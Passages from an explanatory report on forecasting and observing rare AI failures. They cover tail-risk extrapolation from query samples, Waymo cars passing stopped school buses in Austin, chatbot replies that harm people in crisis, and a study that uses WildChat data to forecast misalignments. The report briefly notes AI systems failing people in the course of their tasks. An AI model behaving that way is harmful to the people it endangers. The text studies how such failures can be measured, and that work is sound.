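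The method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the riskiest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts depend on the strong assumption that queries in deployment come from the same mix as those in the sample, so a sample with no queries from people in crisis can't be used to forecast the risk to them. They also assume that the pattern among the riskiest queries continues beyond the sample. Because the method uses only ten of these queries, a few unusual ones can change the result. Jones and colleagues tested it on models from 2024, with deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the sample, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

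### Failures that nobody records

The violations in Austin became known because the buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Few other situations are routinely filmed. A car that regularly failed to give way to wheelchair users, for example, might leave no record outside the company.

Even the bus records are incomplete. Claims Journal reports 19 violations in Austin, Education Week reports 23, and Bot Mutiny reports that the NHTSA filing lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district. The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a district can cite only the violations it detects.

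Waymo may know how many stopped buses its cars have encountered, which would make it possible to calculate a failure rate. But a car can't log a bus it doesn't recognise, so the company's count could leave out some of the worst failures.

Chatbot conversations are even harder for outsiders to observe. Families and lawyers publicize some terrible cases, but these can't show how often such failures happen, and people who were helped have little reason to come forward. OpenAI can search the conversations, but it also decides what counts as a bad reply and which results to publish.

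In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a partial substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with OpenAI's recent private data. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with AI agents, which WildChat hardly covers.

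An outside researcher could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of common failures in ordinary chats. But people who agree to publish their conversations may be less likely to discuss suicide, and 100,000 conversations are too few to measure anything much rarer than one in 30,000. Sheahan and Carroll could check their forecasts only because they work at OpenAI and had its private data.
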